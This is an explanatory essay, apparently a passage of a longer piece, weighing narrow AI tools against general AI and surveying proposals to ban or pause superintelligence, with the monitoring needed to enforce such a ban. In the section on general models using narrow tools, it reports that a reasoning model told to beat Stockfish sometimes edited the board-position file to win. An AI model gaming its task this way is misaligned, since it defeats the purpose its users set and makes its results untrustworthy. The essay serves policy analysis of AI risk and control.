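In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that AI has since moved in the direction he described, and that systems of many components now dominate. Engineers do build systems this way, but the components are often copies of the same general model. The AI agents in Mayer's project, for example, all ran on general models. Ngo seems to have been right that shared abilities favour one broad model.

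### Do the benefits require general AI?

The writer Karl von Wendt argued in 2023 that people do not need general AI to have an amazing future. He noted that technology has always been specialised. Cars and planes serve different purposes, yet together they would astonish someone from the 17th century. He thought AlphaFold was more valuable to humanity than language models because it could speed up medical progress without needing a model of the world that includes itself. He acknowledged that a well-behaved superintelligence could do more, and that building hundreds of separate systems might cost more. But he argued that the extra benefits of general AI are not worth the risk while nobody knows how to control it.

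Anthony Aguirre makes a similar case in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would prevent people from building AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general, but encourage them to build many other kinds. Unlike von Wendt, he does not require every tool to be narrow. Users could keep a chatbot with broad knowledge and little autonomy, so they would give up much less under his proposal.

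Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues also favour specialisation, in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026). They question whether humans are truly general, call general AI a flawed concept for describing the future, and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. But a system that can learn almost any speciality is already a general AI, so this proposal would change what people aim for more than it would reduce the danger.

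Medicine is a good test of how much people would give up by using narrow tools instead of general AI. A new drug often takes more than ten years to develop. Suppose one takes twelve, with four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. A general AI that did the laboratory work instantly would cut the total to eight years, while a narrow tool that halved the laboratory work would cut it to ten. The general AI would save two more years than the narrow tool, a smaller advantage than its superior intelligence might suggest.

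The benefit could be much larger if a general AI could predict which drug candidates would fail. That requires knowing how the whole body works, and predicting the shape of one protein provides only a small part of that knowledge. A collection of narrow tools might eventually make such predictions, but somebody would have to know which tools to build.

### Where narrow systems still lead

Narrow systems have kept a very large lead in chess. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs AI competitions, held a tournament for general language models. OpenAI's o3 won, but some models lost games because they repeatedly tried illegal moves. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200. Stockfish, a free chess engine, is at about 3,600 on computer rating lists. The two scales are not quite the same, but if they were, the usual formula would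 give o3 an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((3,600 − 1,200)/400))

This is about one point in a million games. General models have improved since then, but they had a long way to go.

The same is true of weather forecasting. GenCast, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, learned from four decades of weather records. In a 2024 paper, its makers reported that it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 97 percent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. It produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own narrow AI system alongside its physics-based model. A chatbot asked about tomorrow's weather will normally look up a forecast from systems like these.

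Biologists also use specialised tools to predict protein structure. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured, and its successors are specialised too. A general model can explain what a protein does, but a biologist who needs the position of each atom would have the model run a program like AlphaFold.

In programming, general models have overtaken specialised ones. OpenAI prepared a version of its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with hand-designed strategies for choosing which answers to submit. It scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. In February 2025 the company reported that o3, a later general model without those strategies, had scored about 396 on the same problems under the same limit on submissions, enough for a gold medal. o3 had learned to check its programs by writing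 simpler, slower ones and comparing the results.

The table compares these fields with driving, translation and formal proof.

| Field | Stronger systems | Exact score? | Training data | Knowledge of the world needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Narrow | Yes | Unlimited, from self-play | None |
| Weather | Narrow | Yes, what happened next | Decades of records | Little |
| Protein structure | Narrow | Yes, measured shapes | Many sequences, fewer shapes | Little |
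| Driving | Narrow | Partly | Millions of miles | A lot |
| Formal proof | General, for research | Yes | Little written by people | Some |
| Programming | General | Partly, from tests | Plentiful | A lot |
| Translation | General | No | Plentiful | A lot |

The need for world knowledge explains where narrow systems stay ahead better than exact scoring or plentiful data does. A weather forecast starts from millions of measurements and always answers the same kind of question, so training on novels or court judgments adds almost nothing. A translator or programmer has to understand what somebody meant, and almost any text might help with that. Exact scoring is not enough to keep narrow systems ahead, because developers of general models can also use Lean to check proofs. Plentiful data is not enough either, because narrow translation systems lost their lead even though there were always huge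 numbers of translated sentences.

Driving is an exception. A driver needs to know a lot about how people behave, yet by April 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week with systems built for driving. A car must react within a fraction of a second using its own computers, and a large general model may be too slow. Waymo had also done years of specialised testing, which a company would not want to repeat for each new model.

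A general model can also use narrow systems. It does not need to play chess well if it can run the chess engine Stockfish. This arrangement is often best for users, but better narrow tools can therefore make general AI more useful and increase demand for it. The combination is also less predictable than the tool alone. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that an OpenAI reasoning model told to win against Stockfish sometimes edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces.

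### What general models cost and earn

A general model is expensive to develop, but its maker can spread the cost over many uses. Suppose a model costs $1 billion and is good enough for 10,000 kinds of work. That comes to $100,000 for each kind. Building a separate tool for each at $2 million apiece would cost $20 billion. Most of these tools would never have enough customers to recover their cost, so nobody would build them.

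Narrow tools can still be the better choice for tasks that people repeat very often, because they are usually much cheaper to run. A $2 million tool that saves one cent per task compared with a general model pays for itself after 200 million tasks. A large online shop might reach that number quickly, but a law firm never would. If the general model becomes cheaper and the saving falls to a tenth of a cent, the tool needs two billion tasks to pay for itself.

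A narrow tool may also become outdated before it has earned back its cost. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg described a language model with 50 billion weights that it had trained largely on financial documents. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did better than Bloomberg's model on several of the same tests.

The fastest-growing source of AI revenue in early 2026 was software that acts for its users. Anthropic said in February that its annualised revenue had reached $14 billion, with more than $2.5 billion (about 18 percent) from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Programmers also use Anthropic's models through other companies' products. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* lists Claude Code, which it says "defined the era of coding agents", among the reasons Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. These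 customers are paying for software that can handle varied work and act on its own, since a programming agent has to read a vague request, search through unfamiliar files, run tests and decide what to try next.

Narrow AI also makes a lot of money, though mostly in advertising. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertisements that its ranking systems choose for each user. That was far more than any chatbot company earned. Yet Meta still wanted general AI, and it used its profits to build data centres and set up a laboratory for superintelligence.

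Narrow tools could benefit the public enormously even if no company earns much from them. Google DeepMind gives away AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and governments publish weather forecasts for free. This supports von Wendt's argument about what humanity needs, but it also suggests that companies have less reason to choose narrow tools on their own.

### How much of the demand could tools meet?

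Narrow tools could probably meet most of the demand for predictions and designs in fields with good measurements, such as weather, protein structure and parts of engineering. They could also handle routine work that people repeat millions of times. They are much less suited to ordinary office work, where each request is a little different and few are common enough to justify a separate tool. A general chatbot that only gives advice could help with much of this work, but some customers would pay more for an agent that does the work itself.

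Narrow tools would do almost nothing to reduce the demand for general AI as a way to get ahead of rivals. Better weather forecasts will not satisfy a government that wants general AI because another country may get it first, and a company that hopes to automate all of its competitors' work will not settle for a translator. Narrow tools also provide no advantage over rivals if they are available to everyone.

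Suppose, for illustration, that general AI would be worth $10 trillion a year and narrow tools could provide $7 trillion of that. Humanity would then gain only $3 trillion a year by going further, which could easily be too little to justify a serious risk of extinction. But a company that expects to capture a tenth of the extra value would still stand to gain $300 billion a year, compared with $1 trillion without the tools. Its owners are also only a tiny fraction of the people who would suffer if the AI caused a catastrophe.

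Tools would therefore reduce the reward for building general AI without removing it. They might help more by making a legal limit on general AI easier to accept. In this example, voters who already had good medicines, forecasts and translations would give up $3 trillion a year instead of $10 trillion.

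## What would stop someone else from building general AI

A laboratory that builds only narrow tools does not stop others from building general AI, as a commenter on *What would defuse unfriendly AI?* objected in 2011. Another commenter doubted that an unrestricted system would always beat a limited one, and gave the example of cancer and the immune system. The reply was that the dangerous system does not have to win every time, because "one win will be enough".

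### The chance that at least one developer goes ahead

Suppose n developers are able to build a dangerous general AI, and each independently has a probability p of doing so. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Each developer's chance of going ahead | 1 developer | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
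| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 98.8% |

If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance, persuading one of them to build only narrow tools reduces the combined chance from 40.1 to 37 percent. Halving the chance for all ten reduces it to 22.4 percent. A measure that partly reduces every developer's chance can therefore lower the combined chance more than one that eliminates a single developer's.

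Real developers do not decide independently, because they read the same research and hear about the same accidents. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a frightening accident makes all ten developers hold back, and that otherwise each has a 10 percent chance of going ahead. Each developer's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is 32.6 percent, down from 40.1 percent if they decided independently. News can also raise the risk, since a rumour that one company is close to success might persuade the other nine to hurry.

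The number of developers can also grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, and with no change in the price of computation, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, which many more organisations could afford.

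The formula also treats going ahead as the catastrophe itself. A developer might make its AI safe, and might even use it to stop the others, which would be a pivotal achievement in Yudkowsky's sense. The formula also leaves out enforcement, which can lower p for everyone. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

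### Banning general AI but keeping tools

One answer is to ban the dangerous kind of AI everywhere and let people keep building tools, but it is difficult to define which systems the ban should cover.

Anthony Aguirre would draw the line mainly by autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his scheme in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, developers need no permission to train a system that is strong in only one of the three, such as AlphaFold. They must register with the government any system that is strong in two. For a system that is strong in all three, the government must approve a safety plan before training starts, and the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm before anyone uses the system.

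Aguirre also proposes two limits on computation. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications), or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until an international agreement raised the limits. A data centre running at the second limit would take nearly four months to reach the first.

He would also make the developers of a system that is strong in all three properties liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability rules would apply if the system was weak, narrow or passive, used little computing power, or came with a guarantee of safety. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by giving up any one of the three properties.

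Legal liability should work fairly well for harms that a company can pay for. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that however much damage it does, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre's licences and computing limits matter more for catastrophes.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helps to run, published a much shorter proposal. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its preamble is favourable to AI tools, but the statement does not explain how an inspector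 would recognise a project heading for superintelligence.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft treaty before the statement appeared, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, is more detailed and much stricter than Aguirre's plan. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would have prohibited it.

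Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years.

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They want the ban to be as narrow as possible, with explicit exceptions for safe tools such as self-driving cars. People could keep using existing AI. The halt might last for decades.

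Someone can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still reject a treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues much more fully that superintelligence is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or that one is needed now.

### Which side of the line is a theorem prover on?

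A prover built from a language model is a good test of these proposals because its makers can truthfully call it a tool for one task. A university might train a small prover from scratch on formal proofs, using 10²¹ operations. A company might instead fine-tune a general model that took 10²⁶ operations to train.

The university's prover is easy to classify. It is strong in intelligence at most, and it is below every computing limit.

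Under Aguirre's rules, the company has to count all the computation that went into the general model as well as the fine-tuning, so it would have to register the prover, though it would still be under the cap. The company could claim the prover is narrow, but Aguirre counts a system as strongly general if it has a wide scope and performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. A fine-tuned prover that can still write essays and plan a journey would probably meet that test. If somebody could also easily turn it into an agent, it would be strong in all three properties and need government approval.

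This seems right, because the result depends on what the system can do rather than what its makers call it. But the company would struggle to show that fine-tuning had removed the other abilities. The accounting rule also has an odd effect on AlphaProof. Aguirre counts the computation behind a model's training data, and AlphaProof learned from problems that Gemini had translated, so AlphaProof's total would include the training of Gemini, even though AlphaProof can only propose proof steps. It would have to qualify for lighter treatment by being narrow rather than small.

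MIRI's draft would prohibit training a new general model of that size for any purpose. It is less clear whether the company could fine-tune an existing one. The exception for specialised AI counts in the company's favour. However, rewarding a model for proofs that a checker accepts resembles how companies train general models to reason, so an inspector might treat a new method for provers as forbidden research.

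Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would temporarily put stricter limits on the company. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations until a new government department had safety rules in place.

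| Proposal | Main line | University's small prover | Company's fine-tuned prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Better than all humans at nearly all mental tasks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Aguirre's plan | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence together, or over 10²⁷ operations | Allowed, perhaps after a safety review | Registration, and perhaps government approval |
| MIRI's draft agreement | New training above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed | Illegal with a new base model, uncertain with an existing one |
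| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, plus a pause from 10²⁵ operations | Allowed | Illegal during the pause |

The stricter plans would thus allow narrow tools but not the way companies now build many of the best ones. Developers would have to make more provers and translators from scratch or from smaller general models, and the resulting tools would probably be weaker.

### A narrow AI that stops others

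Narrow tools might also help enforce a ban. But the commenter who worried in 2011 about somebody else's AI thought the best protection was a system able to "monitor and understand pretty much everything", and that such a system would more or less have to be a friendly general AI. Ben Goertzel proposed a similar system called "AI Nanny", a moderately superhuman AI that would watch over humanity and delay anything more powerful.

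Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued in *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) that stopping others from building general AI might not require a general AI. In the first step of his two-step plan, the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. They then use it to run a worldwide surveillance system that finds people who might build general AI without permission and stops them in time. Because the system would consist of narrow tools, it should be much less likely than Goertzel's Nanny to develop aims of its own.

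The second step would produce too many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are secretly working on forbidden AI, and a program flags 99 percent of them and only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 guilty people and about 8 million innocent ones, so only about one suspect in 8,000 would be guilty. Police could not investigate all the suspects properly.

Watching fewer people works far better. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. If there were 20,000 and 100 of them were breaking the rules, the same program would flag 99 guilty people and about 20 innocent ones. Chips are also easier to watch than people, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

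### Tools for checking an agreement

Governments that don't trust each other need evidence that nobody is cheating, and some of it could come from the chips themselves. For instance, a monitoring station can send a chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station. Several stations can locate it more precisely.

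Narrow AI could help detect attempts to build general AI. Image classifiers could look for new data centres in satellite photographs, and other programs could search electricity records for unexplained demand. Translation programs could help inspectors read foreign planning documents and job advertisements. None of these tools needs to be general, and a person can check each suspicious case before anyone accuses a government.

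Theorem provers might make the monitoring software easier to trust. If the United States wrote the software, China would worry that it also stole secrets. A proof that the software reports only the amount of computation would help, because Chinese engineers could check the proof with a program they had written themselves. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes a large government programme to prove that AI systems have features such as a working off-switch. A proof about the monitoring software would still not establish that the chips in a particular building were running the approved version. That would take tamper-resistant hardware or an on-site inspector.

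Scher and colleagues are cautious about relying on such technology now. They think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and that governments would have to find existing chips through intelligence work, business records and surprise inspections. A country could keep unreported chips off any monitoring system. Better tools might later allow fewer inspections, but governments would still need to know where the chips are.

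Detecting a forbidden project is also useless if nobody acts to stop it. MIRI's draft agreement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and allows countries to go further to disrupt the project. If the project belonged to a nuclear power, sabotage or an air strike could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Who would control the controllers?

A system that can stop anyone from building general AI gives great power to whoever runs it. The 2011 discussion raised the fear of a worldwide dictatorship, and Turchin's plan comes very close to describing one. Its first step is also dangerous, because other nuclear powers would have good reason to resist a rival that was about to gain permanent control over them. A government that had disarmed all its competitors could also build general AI itself.

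A treaty based on chips would require much less surveillance, but it would still involve tracking researchers and restricting what they publish. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the inspectors' powers, sharing control among several countries and making the process transparent.

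How convincing this argument is depends on whether somebody would otherwise build superintelligence soon. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks there is no such risk and that the danger comes from authoritarian people who control ordinary software. Someone who agrees with her would see the new surveillance powers as harmful, with almost no benefit, while someone who thinks superintelligence is a few years away would see limited inspections of data centres as a small burden.

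Narrow monitoring tools can lower the stakes of this disagreement, though they don't settle it. A device that reports only how much computation a chip has done gives a government less power than one that reads every researcher's messages.

### Governments and companies at the end of 2026

No country had banned superintelligence by the end of November 2026, and the American government was relying mainly on voluntary measures. In June President Trump signed an order under which companies can choose to share advanced models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September he and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Standard reports that another of his orders, 14409, rules out mandatory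 licensing of new models.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. This could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither government has promised to limit what it builds. The agreement is at most an early step compared with MIRI's draft.

Opinion within the companies is divided. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all asked for more government oversight, and that several employees of AI companies endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill. One of those employees, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

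In late November, days after Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI and said the whole industry should probably act very differently. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to step in. The formula describes this situation, in which each developer may see the danger but expects the others to continue.

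The first proposals in Congress were milder than a ban. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to require government testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sanders and Casar's bill would go much further. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, people who recklessly broke certain parts of it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the new department could order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems.

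The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Today's best general models might fit that description. The sponsors' announcement, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Translators and chess engines clearly fit neither definition, but a general model sold as a prover might fit at least one of them.

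The House and Senate versions of the bill were both still in committee in November. That month's elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban to be their first priority. But bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

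Supporters of a ban also have to answer the argument that China would go ahead anyway. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, replies that China worries about extinction too, and that it is too early to give up on an agreement. Sanders and Casar's bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy. If MIRI's estimate is right, an American ban without an agreement might delay the most advanced AI by only about six months.
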